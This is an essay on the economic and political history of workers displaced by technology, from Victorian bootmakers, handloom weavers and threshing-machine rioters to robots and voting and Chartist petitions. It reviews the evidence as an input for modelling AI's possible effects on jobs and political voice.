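In the mid-nineteenth century, bootmaking was one of England's largest trades. Craftsmen cut, stitched and soled boots by hand until the late 1850s, when sewing machines began to replace hand stitching. According to the newsletter Platypus Economics, about 220,000 people worked in the industry in 1851 and 213,000 in 1911. From these two numbers alone, a modeler might conclude that machinery had almost no effect on bootmakers.

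Historians usually sort occupations into about 800 categories, but the descriptions people gave on census forms contain about 15,000, according to the economic historian Hillary Vipond's *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain* (2022). For her doctoral thesis, *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2024), Vipond used machine learning to sort these descriptions by task in 180 million census records from 1851 to 1911. She found that 152,000 handcraft jobs in English bootmaking had disappeared and 144,000 jobs requiring new skills had appeared.

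The occupations that shrank included binders, mostly women who sewed the upper part of the boot together by hand, and cordwainers, mostly men who made shoes in the traditional way. The new occupations included machinists, riveters, machine operators, foremen, managers and clerks. Vipond thinks the number of cordwainers fell because employers divided the work into specialized tasks, and that no single machine replaced them.

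Handcraft jobs declined in every county, but the new jobs appeared mainly in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire. A binder in Devon who wanted to become a sewing machinist would probably have had to move.

Vipond then linked individuals from one census to the next and found that people already in the trade, particularly men, rarely lost their work. The trade shrank because young men stopped entering it. Vipond (2020), a post of preliminary results with the same title as the thesis, had estimated that about 30,000 female bootmakers became unemployed because of technology and that 110,000 men were displaced. After linking the records, she concluded instead that most of the lost jobs were ones that young people never took.

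Linking errors are unlikely to have produced this result, because false links make it look as if more people left a trade than did. British censuses also recorded birthplaces in detail, which helps to distinguish people with the same name, and Vipond's findings held up when she changed the linking rules. Her results are probably more reliable for men, since marriage makes women hard to follow by name. Binders also had a harder time than most bootmakers. Nearly every county lost 90 percent of them, a fall of about 4 percent a year even if spread over the whole sixty years. A modeler could use the order of events, with entry falling while incumbents stayed, but would need the share of incumbents who left in each decade to set a numerical target.

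### Weavers and spinners as counterexamples

In bootmaking and telephone operation, jobs for newcomers disappeared faster than incumbents left, and incumbents lost less than you would expect from the fall in jobs. Incumbent handloom weavers kept their work but lost most of their income, because pay collapsed while newcomers were still joining the trade. Young people in the weaving districts had fewer alternatives than the young men who avoided bootmaking or the young women who could not become operators.

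The later decline of weaving was also too fast to be explained by retirement alone. If careers lasted forty years, as in the farm example, and nobody joined after 1835, about 141,000 of that year's 188,000 weavers would still have been of working age in 1845. Only 60,000 were left, so about 81,000 must have quit early or died. With thirty-year careers, it would still be about 65,000. Linked records can't show what happened to them, because the records Vipond used begin in 1851, when few weavers were left.

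Hand spinners fared worse. Past and Present's *A historical episode of job destroying technology* puts their number in Britain around 1770 at about 700,000, or about 8 percent of the population, which is well below the estimates based on fiber supply. It finds that widespread unemployment and underemployment continued until at least the 1830s. By then, most of the women who had spun before mechanization would have been old or dead, so much of the loss must have fallen on their daughters and granddaughters. Spinning also closed to newcomers, but here they had too little other work.

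### Young workers and AI

If AI is displacing workers now, the cases of the bootmakers and operators suggest that hiring of young people would fall first, and some evidence fits this. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, researchers at Stanford, used records from the payroll company ADP to compare jobs by how much of the work AI could do. In 2025 they reported that employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen for young workers, while exposure made little difference for older ones. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers.

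The 19 percent is a gap between groups, so it does not mean that AI has eliminated 19 percent of young people's jobs. It also can't show whether the young people who would otherwise have been hired found other work, which was the most important question for the generations that followed the telephone operators.

A 2026 review from Brookings, a research institute in Washington, calls the evidence on AI and jobs inconclusive. It cites a study by Iscenko and Millet, who found that job advertisements had declined more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the decline began in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They think rising interest rates fit the timing better. Employers may also have hired too many people in the exposed occupations during the pandemic, or the work may be easier to do remotely, and either could have affected employment independently of AI.

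These explanations are hard to rule out because we would expect almost any hiring slowdown to reduce entry. Employers usually find it easier to leave a post empty than to dismiss someone. If high interest rates led software companies to cut back, new graduates would suffer first, just as they would if AI had taken over the work of junior programmers. A fall in entry like that in the historical cases is therefore a poor test of whether AI is the cause. A better test would compare employers in the same industry that adopted AI at different times, as Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities.

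Another study in the review, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, used a public household survey and found that unemployment had risen less among workers in more exposed occupations. Despite the apparent conflict, this finding and the payroll results could both be right, because the survey classifies unemployed people by their last job. A graduate who never gets a first programming job does not count as an unemployed programmer, so unemployment rates by occupation are much better for detecting displaced incumbents than people who could not get in. The survey's much smaller sample also makes it hard to study narrow age groups.

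### Would a faster change spare incumbents?

The main objection to applying the bootmakers' experience to AI is that their industry changed slowly. Vipond told Platypus Economics that she thinks the slow pace mattered a great deal, because older workers could finish their careers in the old trade. She said a faster change would make such an adjustment much harder.

Suppose again that careers last forty years and that workers' ages are evenly spread. If a trade stops hiring, 75 of every 100 workers will still be of working age ten years later. How many of those 75 must leave the trade depends on how many jobs are left.

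| Yearly fall in jobs | Jobs left after ten years | Incumbents not yet retired | Incumbents without a job in the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82 | 75 | 0 |
| 5% | 60 | 75 | 15 |
| 10% | 35 | 75 | 40 |
| 25% | 6 | 75 | 69 |

A trade that shrinks by 2 percent a year can keep every incumbent and still hire a few newcomers. If it shrinks by more than about 2.5 percent a year, some incumbents must leave early even if it hires nobody. Bootmaking lost roughly two-thirds of its old handcraft jobs over sixty years, or about 1.8 percent a year. The number of weavers fell by almost 11 percent a year between 1835 and 1845.

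The threshold is higher in occupations that people usually leave after a few years, as most young operators did. It is lower if employers prefer cheap young workers to experienced ones, as some mill owners did when they hired women for the power looms. Vipond's explanation also depends on demand. Slow adoption protected existing workers because some customers still wanted boots made the old way, and cheaper boots sold in larger numbers. If AI could do a whole job for less than it costs a worker to live, slow adoption would only delay the loss.

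New jobs also take time to appear. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which asks why job losses show up before job creation, looks at American employment in successive groups of new firms. Groups that started between 1978 and 1993 kept about 80 percent of their initial employment over their first five years, so most of the jobs they added lasted. If much of the work that replaces a lost occupation comes from firms that do not exist yet, people displaced by a fast decline could have to wait for it.

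Brookings finds that the mix of occupations in the United States has changed over the past three years about as fast as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996. It changed faster in the 1910s, 1940s and 1950s. The overall pace is not unusual so far, but an economy-wide total could hide a sudden change in one occupation, as the national count of telephone operators did in the 1920s.

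Dial telephone service took almost sixty years to replace manual switching across the country, but in any one city the change came overnight. A displaced operator could move to a city that still had switchboards, and some did move away. An AI system can reach every office in a country at about the same time, which would remove that option. However, the office jobs most exposed to AI are spread fairly evenly across the United States, so people who lose them may find other work nearby, unlike the binders whose replacements worked in two counties.

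## Comparisons between places: machines, unrest and votes

A disempowerment model needs an estimate of how losing work affects people's political voice. Linked records track displaced people's work but not their political activity, so researchers have estimated this effect by comparing places. If parishes with more machines had more riots, dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives the number of extra riots per machine.

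Simply comparing places that adopted a machine with places that didn't can mislead, because the places differ in other ways. For example, farmers might avoid buying machines where they expect laborers to burn their barns, which would make machines look more harmless than they are. Researchers therefore look for an instrumental variable, an outside factor that changed how many machines a place had and could have affected its politics only through the machines. Dividing the factor's effect on riots by its effect on the number of machines gives an estimate of how many riots each machine caused. The calculation fails if the factor influenced politics in any other way, and no test can fully rule that out.

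### Threshing machines and the riots of 1830–32

Threshing loosens grain from its husks. English farm laborers did it by hand in winter, and it could provide up to half their income in those months. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers adopted it faster after 1810, as it became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold.

In August 1830, laborers in Kent began a wave of arson, looting and machine breaking that spread to 45 counties. The Swing riots took their name from "Captain Swing", the signature on many of the threatening letters farmers received. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Army units ended the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

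Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, located threshing machines by searching 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned them, such as notices of farms for sale, and adding machines listed in official farming surveys. They compared 9,674 parishes, of which about 14 percent had at least one riot between 1830 and 1832 and about 5 percent had a recorded machine. Riots occurred in 13.6 percent of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent of parishes with one. After adjusting for differences such as population density and distance from the first riot, they found 0.35 to 0.39 more riots for each recorded machine. The average parish had 0.31 riots.

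The outside factor was soil. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh profitably, and British farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil averaged 0.037 fewer recorded machines and 0.206 fewer riots than parishes with none, or about 5.6 riots per machine. With the adjustments, the estimate is 6.4 to 6.6, with a margin of error from roughly 3 to 10.

Heavy-soil and light-soil parishes were similar in population density, spending on poor relief and the share of land under cereals, which makes it more plausible that soil affected unrest only through the machines. They also had similar amounts of unrest before 1830, but this is weaker evidence because Caprettini and Voth found only 679 earlier incidents in about seventy years. But light-soil parishes grew more wheat, so a poor wheat harvest could have hurt their laborers more even where no farmer owned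 a machine.

Caprettini and Voth explain the large gap between 0.4 and 6.4 riots per machine partly by farmers' reluctance to buy machines where they feared protest, and partly by missing records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had advertisements that mentioned one. Many parishes counted as having no machine must therefore have had several, which narrows the measured difference between parishes with and without recorded machines.

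The missing records also mean that the larger estimate measures riots per recorded machine, not per actual machine. If the sources recorded only about one machine in nine everywhere, each actual machine caused about 0.7 riots. A model that uses the true number of machines would need this smaller figure.

It would be even more useful to know how many riots followed from a given loss of work. Caprettini and Voth put winter unemployment at 7.6 percent where the machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere. But average winter unemployment in their data was 12.8 percent, so these figures probably measure the rise in unemployment from summer to winter. If so, a difference of about 2 percentage points in that rise went with a doubled chance of riot. However, the unemployment figures date from 1834, after rioters had destroyed many machines.

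The timing of the riots is a reason to doubt models in which lost work immediately produces unrest. Threshing machines spread quickly in the twenty years before 1830, but light-soil parishes were no more restless than others during that time. The riots came after bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Displacement seems to have had more effect on where people rioted than on when they did.

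The link between machines and unrest was weaker where laborers could find other work nearby. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by distance from 15 manufacturing centers and found that the effect of a machine was only a third as large in the closer half, where a laborer could more easily leave for a town job. The effect was larger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, turning it into private farms where laborers could no longer graze a cow or a few sheep. Both findings rest on simple comparisons, because soil predicts machines too weakly within half of the sample. But the first agrees with the history of American farms, which people left mainly when other jobs were available. A model in which displacement has the same effect on protest everywhere would leave out the availability of other work, which seems to be the condition that matters most.

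Riots may also have slowed the adoption of machines. According to the abstract of *Rage Against the Machines*, the 2017 working paper that preceded the article, technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the riot areas. In a model, political action would then feed back into the machine share. The claim doesn't appear in the published article's conclusions, so it is a weak basis for a parameter.

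### Whether the riots won votes for reform

Riots can influence a government even when the rioters have no vote. Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, used the Great Reform Act of 1832 to test economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory that rulers share power when riots make them fear a revolution. According to the theory, rulers could promise the poor more money instead, but nobody would believe they would keep paying once the danger had passed, whereas voting rights are harder to take back.

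The dates suit such a test because most of the riots fell between the general elections of summer 1830 and spring 1831. In March 1831 the House of Commons approved the reform bill by 302 votes to 301, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, asked the king to dissolve Parliament. The election that followed was in effect a referendum on the bill, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed. The Whigs and their Radical allies raised their share of English seats from 42.9 to 56.6 percent.

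Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. After adjusting for earlier election results and local conditions, they found that each additional riot was associated with a Whig share of seats 0.47 percentage points higher. The Whig share was also about 14 points higher in constituencies with more than one riot nearby than in otherwise similar ones with one or none.

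Their outside factor was distance from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where they place the first riots, measured in days of walking along the roads of the time. The riots spread along the main roads, so places closer to Kent had more of them. This method gives about 2.5 points per riot, five times the simple estimate.

Distance from Kent is a riskier outside factor than soil, because much else differed between the southeast of England and the far north and west. When Aidt and Franck also adjusted for latitude and longitude, distance no longer predicted riots within 10 km well enough for a reliable estimate, although it still did for riots within 30 km. Their other checks are more persuasive. Riots in 1830–31 did not predict how the same constituencies voted in 1826, 1830 or 1835, and riots 50 to 75 km away had no measurable effect on votes in 1831. If riots had simply happened in places that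 leaned toward the Whigs, they should also have predicted the votes in the earlier elections.

Aidt and Franck conclude that landowners and townspeople who saw the violence firsthand accepted a limited reform because they feared something worse. The Whigs had wanted reform long before the riots, and the bill still needed the approval of the House of Lords and the king. Aidt and Franck say that Parliament would surely have been reformed eventually without the riots, "but not in 1832".

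Protests by laborers who had lost winter work to a machine helped widen the right to vote, the reverse of what a disempowerment loop predicts. But the new votes went to people with more property, not to the laborers. A model with one variable for the public's political voice should therefore show a rise after 1830, while a model that tracks the displaced group separately should show a burst of protest, severe punishment and no new formal power.

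The wider representation may have encouraged more political activity. Aidt and Leon-Ablan, in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?*, found that petitioning increased in areas that gained representation under the act, and that losing representation had the opposite effect. Gains in political influence could therefore reinforce themselves, as losses could.

In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues report that fear of revolution preceded reform in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa, as it did in England. But this link depends on rulers having something to fear. If AI systems replaced soldiers and police officers, riots might frighten a government much less, and an estimate of the link's strength based on 1831 would be too favorable to displaced workers.

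### Industrial robots and voting

Modern displaced workers can vote, so researchers can look for the effect of machines in election results. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether industrial robots helped Donald Trump win the US presidential election of 2016. They had no count of robots for each county. Instead, they took the growth in robots per 1,000 workers in each industry nationwide between 2011 and 2015, and weighted it by each industry's share of local employment. If a tenth of an area's workers made cars, and car makers had added 10 robots per 1,000 workers, the car industry would add 1 to the area's exposure. (These numbers are invented.)

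Across 3,108 counties, each additional robot per 1,000 workers was associated with a rise of 0.5 to 2.0 points in the Republican share of the two-party vote since 2012. The lowest figure comes from comparing counties only within the same state. To rule out recent local shocks, Frey and colleagues recalculated exposure from each area's mix of industries in 1980. Their preferred estimate from this method is 1.3 points, with a margin of error from about 0.6 to 2.1. Estimates based on robot adoption in Europe ranged from 1.6 to 6.8 points, but in the fullest version European adoption predicted American exposure too weakly for the result to be informative.

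An area's industries in 1980 are linked to many of its other characteristics, not just how many robots it later got. If voters in old car-making towns moved toward Trump for some other reason, the method would wrongly attribute the shift to robots. Frey and colleagues adjusted for education, race, Chinese imports and jobs at risk of moving abroad, and their results barely changed when they dropped the 5 percent of counties with the most exposure. A few unusual towns are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but a broader change in industrial regions still could.

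Their best-known result is that Hillary Clinton would have won if robot exposure had grown 95 percent less. She would have taken Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and won by 278 electoral votes to 260. But her margin in Pennsylvania would have been only 0.01 points. If the true effect were 1.2 points per robot instead of 1.3, Trump would have kept the state and won by 280 to 258. The claim that Clinton would have won is therefore not well supported, although the effect on votes is reasonably well supported.

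To turn the estimate into a coupling between job losses and votes, a modeler needs to know how many jobs a robot replaces. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were the Robots*, cite research that found each robot eliminated about six jobs in its local area in the United States. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction*, which covers workers in Norway, cites a figure of three for the United States. At those rates, one robot per 1,000 workers would remove three to six jobs per 1,000 workers and move about 13 votes per 1,000. That is roughly two to four votes for each job lost, so most of the people who changed sides had probably not lost a job to a robot.

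Lower wages and worry about the future could account for the rest. The Norwegian study found that workers with more exposure to robots were somewhat more likely to fear that a machine would replace them. Models should therefore make political reaction depend on more than the number of people displaced so far.

Anelli and colleagues studied 83 elections in 14 western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They measured exposure to robots in 192 regions much as Frey and colleagues did, and used robot adoption in the same industries in other countries as the outside factor. More exposed regions moved toward nationalist and radical-right parties. Left-wing parties did not gain, and mainstream left parties may have lost votes.

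Comparing regions hides differences between neighbors, so Anelli and colleagues also estimated exposure to robots for about 100,000 survey respondents. Current jobs are a poor guide to exposure, because someone who lost a factory job to a robot and now cleans a restaurant would look unaffected. They therefore predicted the work each person would probably have done in the early 1990s, based on age, sex, education and region. Their measure combines this prediction with how easily machines could do that work and how fast the country adopted robots. It also covers new workers, such as young people who would once have found work in a factory that no longer hires.

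People with more exposure were more likely to vote for the radical right. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) used the same design in a later article, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, and found that this remained true after they adjusted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and the effects of globalization. They also argue that automation creates winners and losers within the same area, which a comparison of regions can miss.

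These votes are a political response, but it is not clear that they gave workers influence. Trump barely mentioned technology in his campaign. European workers at high risk of automation say they want more redistribution, yet Anelli and colleagues found that exposure to automation moved votes toward parties that mostly offer little of it. The researchers suggest that voters no longer believe left-wing promises of compensation, and that automation has weakened the labor unions that once connected factory workers to the left.

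They also found that people with more exposure were less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could affect politics. Of the findings about robots, this one comes closest to the loop in a disempowerment model, but it concerns what people believed, and the same people were still voting.

Import competition led whole industrial districts to decline. According to Bocconi University, Colantone sees an advantage in automation by contrast, because firms that adopt robots are successful and could pay for redistribution. Whether displaced workers would get any of that money depends on their influence, which a disempowerment model is meant to predict.

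### From local differences to a national total

A comparison between places estimates only the difference in outcomes between those more and less exposed to a machine, but a model of a whole country needs the machine's total effect. One rough check is to multiply each estimate by the average exposure and compare the result with what happened in the country as a whole.

| Effect | Exposure | Total from simple comparison | Total using the outside factor | What happened |
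|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshing machines on riots, 1830–32 | about 600 recorded machines | 210–230 riots | 3,800–3,900 riots | about 3,000 riots |
| Nearby riots on Whig seats, 1831 | 9.4 riots per constituency | 4 points | 24 points | 14 points |
| Robots on Republican vote, 2016 | 0.8 robots per 1,000 workers | 0.4–1.7 points | 1.1 points | 6 points |

The two methods put threshing machines' share of the riots at anything from 7 percent to more than 100 percent. Even at the bottom of its margin of error, the larger estimate implies that machines caused more than 60 percent of the riots. For the election of 1831, the larger estimate implies that the Whigs would have fallen to about a third of the seats without the riots, which is hard to believe. Aidt and Franck say their simple estimate explains about half of the Whig gain, but by this arithmetic it explains about a third.

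The outside factor used to isolate the effect of machines or riots may also reflect other influences. It also measures the effect only in places where the factor made a difference, such as parishes whose farmers would have bought a machine if their soil had been lighter, and those places may have been unusually quick to riot. A modeler could treat the simple and the larger estimates as the ends of a range, which is very wide for the English cases.

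Comparisons also miss anything that affected every place equally. London newspapers reported widespread fear of an uprising in the autumn of 1830. If that fear moved voters in every constituency by 5 points, a comparison between constituencies would not show it. Riots that spread between parishes also distort comparisons. When laborers in a parish with no machines copied their neighbors, their riot made machines look less important, even if a machine had set off the first riot.

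Comparisons between places would work less well for AI. Soil and old industrial specialties worked as outside factors because threshing machines and robots were concentrated in certain places, while the American office jobs most exposed to AI are spread fairly evenly. If AI eliminated a similar share of jobs in every county and voters everywhere reacted, comparing counties would show almost no effect. The robot estimates can't substitute for AI estimates, because they leave out software and mostly cover factory regions, where men without college degrees lost the most work. Researchers could instead compare people by occupation, as Anelli and colleagues did.

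## Records of political voice: petitions, votes, laws and subsidies

The English election of 1831 and the American one of 2016 each show a displaced group's politics at a single moment. Testing a model also requires evidence of how a group's political voice changed over the decades in which its work disappeared. Historians can trace this through petitions, electoral registers, votes in Parliament, statutes and budgets. These records cover political activity (petitions, strikes and riots), formal rights (the right to vote and the number of seats) and results (laws and money).

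### Weavers ask for a legal wage

Cotton weavers were already petitioning Parliament while their pay was high. The Cotton Arbitration Act of 1800 sent pay disputes to arbitrators. When employers in Stockport asked Parliament to repeal it, 4,000 weavers in Bolton reportedly signed a counter-petition in two days. The constable of Bolton did not deny that organizers had added children's names (Chase, 2019, *What Did Chartism Petition For?*).

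By 1808 piece rates were falling, and weavers petitioned for a legal minimum price for their work. A committee of the House of Commons unanimously called the idea "wholly inadmissible in principle", and a second committee in 1811 said it would infringe personal liberty. An MP read out both verdicts on 28 July 1835, when the House was considering much the same request again, and they are recorded for that date in Hansard's *Commons Chamber*, the official report of debates.

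Meanwhile, some weavers had begun to ask for wider political representation as well as wages. Acemoglu and Johnson say that frustration with Parliament's inaction contributed to this demand, and that complaints peaked in 1818–19. In August 1819 the authorities used force to break up a meeting of perhaps 60,000 supporters of political reform in Manchester, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

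In May 1834 John Maxwell, the MP for Lanarkshire, asked for a committee to investigate the distress of 500,000 handloom weavers. Ministers replied that it was too late in the session. When the debate resumed, the House appointed the committee by 70 votes to 42, according to Hansard. The vote was a government defeat, but it overstates support for the weavers' demands. Several MPs wanted an inquiry mainly because they expected it to convince the weavers that Parliament could not raise their pay.

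The committee continued in 1835, after Maxwell had presented a petition from 12,000 weavers in Perth. Its report recommended a law on wages, but only 15 of the committee's 67 members voted for the report, 10 voted against it, and most of the others never attended. John Fielden, a manufacturer and the MP for Oldham, drafted the proposed bill, which would have let local manufacturers set rates that bound everyone in the trade. Its supporters denied that this was a minimum wage, but Poulett Thomson, the president of the Board of Trade, said it was, and that Parliament would next have to fix wages in every other trade.

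On 28 July the Commons voted 129 to 41 against letting Maxwell introduce the bill. John Bowring, who represented Kilmarnock, thought the weavers were wrong but told the House he would not vote, because his constituents had petitioned for wage regulation. Hansard lists him as "paired" with a supporter of the bill, meaning that the two agreed not to vote. The Kilmarnock petitions therefore kept one opponent from voting, but the pairing also removed one supporter's vote.

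The weavers' allies pointed out that Parliament had recently granted £20 million to slave owners in the West Indies when it abolished slavery, and £1 million to the clergy of Ireland. William Gillon, another Scottish MP, invited the government to propose £20 million for the weavers. Shared among the 800,000 people who lived by weaving, by one speaker's count, that would have been £25 each, or about 21 months' pay at the weekly wage of 5 shillings and 6 pence quoted in the debate.

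### Inquiries instead of laws

Maxwell also tried to introduce a much weaker bill, which would only have published the prices that weavers received. He moved it as an amendment to a motion to adjourn, and the House voted to adjourn by 82 to 39 (Hansard, *Hand Loom Weavers*). Thomson said he had no objection to Maxwell introducing the bill on another day, though he would oppose it later, so the 82 votes are a poor measure of opposition to the weavers.

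In July 1837 Maxwell asked for a royal commission, an official inquiry whose members the government appoints. He won by 53 votes to 45. Hansard's printer must have swapped the headings on the lists of names, because 53 names appear under "noes" and 45 under "ayes", with Maxwell and Fielden among the noes and Thomson among the ayes. Anyone who collected votes by name from this page without checking the totals would record the weavers' best-known supporters as their opponents.

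Many of the 53 were Tories, then in opposition to a Whig government, and a general election was weeks away. Some may have wanted to embarrass ministers more than to help weavers. In December Fielden complained that no commissioner had yet set out. According to Hansard, Thomson answered that progress would be slow because weavers lived in almost every county, and reminded the House that he had opposed the inquiry.

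The commission finished its work in 1841 and rejected wage regulation. By then the number of cotton handloom weavers was falling fast. Parliament was still discussing them in March 1848, when an MP who opposed any interference in wages said there had been three inquiries into their condition.

Petitioning won the weavers attention but no law on wages. They did slightly better outside Parliament. In Paisley, near Glasgow, manufacturers signed an agreement in 1829 that set minimum prices for a few common kinds of cloth, and they raised those prices in 1830. In 1833 they agreed to continue for another year but collected no new signatures, so by 1834, according to a letter that the town's MP read to the Commons, the table of prices existed only "in the public mind". A modeler who looked only at statutes would miss this small success.

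The share of weavers who petitioned is hard to estimate. A supporter of the 1835 bill spoke of more than 112,000 petitioners. That is about 60 percent of the 188,000 cotton weavers in the table of headcounts, but 22 percent of Maxwell's count of 500,000 weavers, which includes those in linen, silk and wool. Neither percentage allows for people who signed more than one petition.

### The Chartist petitions

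Fielden told the Commons in December 1837 that its refusal to relieve the weavers had caused the growing demand for the vote. The next year radicals published the People's Charter, which called for votes for all men, a secret ballot, yearly elections, equal constituencies, pay for MPs and an end to the property qualification for MPs. Its supporters, the Chartists, gathered signatures for three national petitions.

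The table lists the votes on the Chartist petitions alongside the earlier votes on the weavers. The Chartist figures come from UK Parliament's *1839 Chartist Petition*, *1842 and 1848 Chartist Petitions* and *1848 Chartist Petition*.

| Year | Request | Signatures | MPs for | MPs against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1834 | Committee on weavers | – | 70 | 42 |
| 1835 | Bill to regulate weavers' wages | over 112,000, on several petitions | 41 | 129 |
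| 1837 | Commission on weavers | – | 53 | 45 |
| 1839 | The Charter | 1.28 million | 46 | 235 |
| 1842 | The Charter | 3.3 million | 49 | 287 |
| 1848 | The Charter | 5.7 million claimed, 1.98 million counted | 17 (later vote) | 222 (later vote) |

Between 1839 and 1842 the number of signatures on Chartist petitions rose by a factor of 2.6, and the Chartists gained three votes in the Commons. We would expect a larger gain if signatures had regularly moved MPs. Chase shows that the Chartists themselves expected little from Parliament. A handloom weaver from Preston said in 1839 that none of the working people who signed had thought for a moment that Parliament would grant the Charter. They petitioned because it gave them a legal reason to hold mass meetings and helped them recruit supporters.

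The number of signatures on a petition mostly reflects how hard organizers worked. Anti-slavery campaigners left petitions on tables for people to come and sign, but Chartists went door to door. In Sheerness, a dockyard town in Kent that Chartism had not reached in 1839, two men collected 800 signatures in four evenings for the second petition. In Tavistock in Devon, canvassers got 1,366 names, about 22 percent of the population, in a borough where 247 people could vote in 1832.

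It isn't clear whether support for Chartism grew or shrank after 1842. The Chartist leader Feargus O'Connor said that the 1848 petition had 5,706,000 signatures when he presented it. A Commons committee counted 1,975,496 and complained of a "gross abuse" of the right to petition, according to its report, reproduced on The Peel Web, a history website. By O'Connor's total, support had risen by more than 70 percent since 1842, but by the committee's count it had fallen by 40 percent. Membership data also suggests a fall, since the number of subscribers to the National Charter Association, the movement's main organization, peaked at 50,000 in 1842, according to *Chartism*, a chapter in the collection *Campaigning for Change*.

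The committee's figure isn't exact either. Thirteen clerks and the House's usual counter worked for a little over seventeen hours, so to count every name, each would have had to count more than two a second. They probably counted sheets and multiplied. The committee also treated many names in the same handwriting as a sign of fraud, but some of those names could have been genuine. Among 156 people in two Essex textile villages who petitioned the prime minister in 1844, 29 could only make a mark, and at least one had a relative write her name for her.

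The totals also include people whom nobody proposed to give the vote. The committee estimated that women made up 8 percent of the names on the 1848 petition. In 1839, they made up 13 to 20 percent in the places that reported them separately. Some towns accepted signatures from children of 10, while a Yorkshire village set the minimum age at 18. The 3.3 million names of 1842 equaled about a third of Britain's adult population, but a smaller share of adults signed.

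Nobody can say how many Chartists were weavers. The three national petitions have not survived, and only three of the surviving local ones, all from 1846 or later, give occupations. Those from Keighley and Oldham list mostly shopkeepers, clergymen and professional men. The Peel Web's *The 1842 Chartist Petition* notes that most signatures came from Yorkshire and Lancashire, where many weavers lived, but so did many factory workers. Britain probably had fewer than 100,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1842, so even if all of them had signed that year's petition, they would have supplied no more than 3 percent of the names. Adding their families and the weavers of other fibers, using the figure of 800,000 from the 1835 debate, raises the limit to about a quarter. The petitions therefore reflect the political activity of British working people in general and are a poor target for any model of one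 displaced trade.

### Weavers who could vote: Preston

In most of Britain, weavers could not vote, but in Preston, Lancashire, nearly every resident man who did not receive poor relief could vote from 1768. Many of these voters were handloom weavers. In December 1830 the weavers helped elect Henry Hunt, the main speaker at the Peterloo meeting, who beat a government minister by 3,730 votes to 3,392. This was one of the few times a largely working-class electorate could choose its own candidate.

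The Reform Act of 1832, which widened the electorate in most towns, narrowed it in Preston. Men who already had the vote kept it as long as they stayed in the borough, but new voters had to occupy property worth at least £10 a year. Hunt lost his seat that December. The number of registered voters fell from more than 6,000 in 1832 to fewer than 3,000 in the 1850s, while the town's population roughly doubled. As old voters died or moved, the law kept most working men from replacing them.

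Over about the same period, the number of cotton handloom weavers in Britain fell by more than three-quarters. Parliament had changed the voting rules for reasons unrelated to the power loom, and weavers would have dropped off the register even if the trade had thrived and been full of young workers. A modeler who compared only the two declines could wrongly conclude that the weavers lost their vote because they lost their work. The case resembles bootmaking more than disempowerment, because incumbents kept what they had and newcomers could not get it.

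It is easier to see what the Preston weavers gained from the votes they still had. An electorate that included weavers had given them a sympathetic MP, Hesketh Fleetwood, who took one of the town's two seats in 1832. He spoke for the inquiry in 1834, voted for the wage bill in 1835 and seconded Fielden's motion for relief in December 1837. He described damp underground rooms he had visited while canvassing in Preston, where families worked sixteen hours a day. But he was one of 658 MPs, and he said he did not see how legislation could raise wages, which was the remedy the weavers wanted.

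Voting in Britain was public until 1872, and printers published poll books that listed each man's vote and often his occupation. Counting the weavers and their votes in successive Preston poll books would show how quickly weavers disappeared from the electorate and whether they voted differently from their neighbors. These counts would be the closest thing in the British record to a yearly measure of a displaced group's formal power, although they would cover only one town.

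### Farmers: fewer people, extra seats

In the 1834 debate Robert Torrens, an economist and MP for Bolton, compared the power loom, which was ruining weavers, with free trade in grain, which would ruin farmers on poor land. Parliament protected those farmers with the Corn Laws, which taxed foreign grain, and he thought the weavers would already have had their inquiry if they had been able to vote. American farmers in the twentieth century are a test of what happens to a shrinking group that can vote and that, for a time, had more than its share of votes.

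Rural areas' advantage in state legislatures grew because many states drew their legislative districts around 1900 and then did not redraw them as people moved to the cities. If a rural district keeps its one seat while its population falls from 40,000 to 20,000, each remaining voter has twice as much influence on the legislature. As people left farms, the formal power of those who stayed therefore increased.

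By the early 1960s, representation was extremely unequal. Alabama still used districts based on the 1900 census, and districts with about a quarter of its people could elect a majority of either house of the legislature. Its largest state senate district had about 41 times as many people as its smallest. Congress had also failed, partly because rural members objected, to redistribute House seats among the states after the 1920 census, the first to find that most Americans lived in towns. In 1960 Atlanta's congressional district had about 824,000 people, three times as many as the smallest in Georgia.

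The Supreme Court ended this within a few years. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962) it allowed voters to challenge unequal districts in federal court. In 1964 *Wesberry v. Sanders* required congressional districts within a state to have nearly equal populations, and *Reynolds v. Sims* applied the same principle to both houses of state legislatures. The rulings did not affect the US Senate, where the least populated states, several of them rural, still have two seats each.

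Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder (2002), in *Equal Votes, Equal Money*, found that within states, counties with more legislators per person had received more state money per person, and that this advantage disappeared after the court rulings. They estimated the shift at about $7 billion a year. This change in formal rights came from a court, not from the counties' own economic decline, and it measurably affected how states distributed money. But rural counties also contained shopkeepers, miners and teachers, so the estimate applies to places rather than to farmers specifically.

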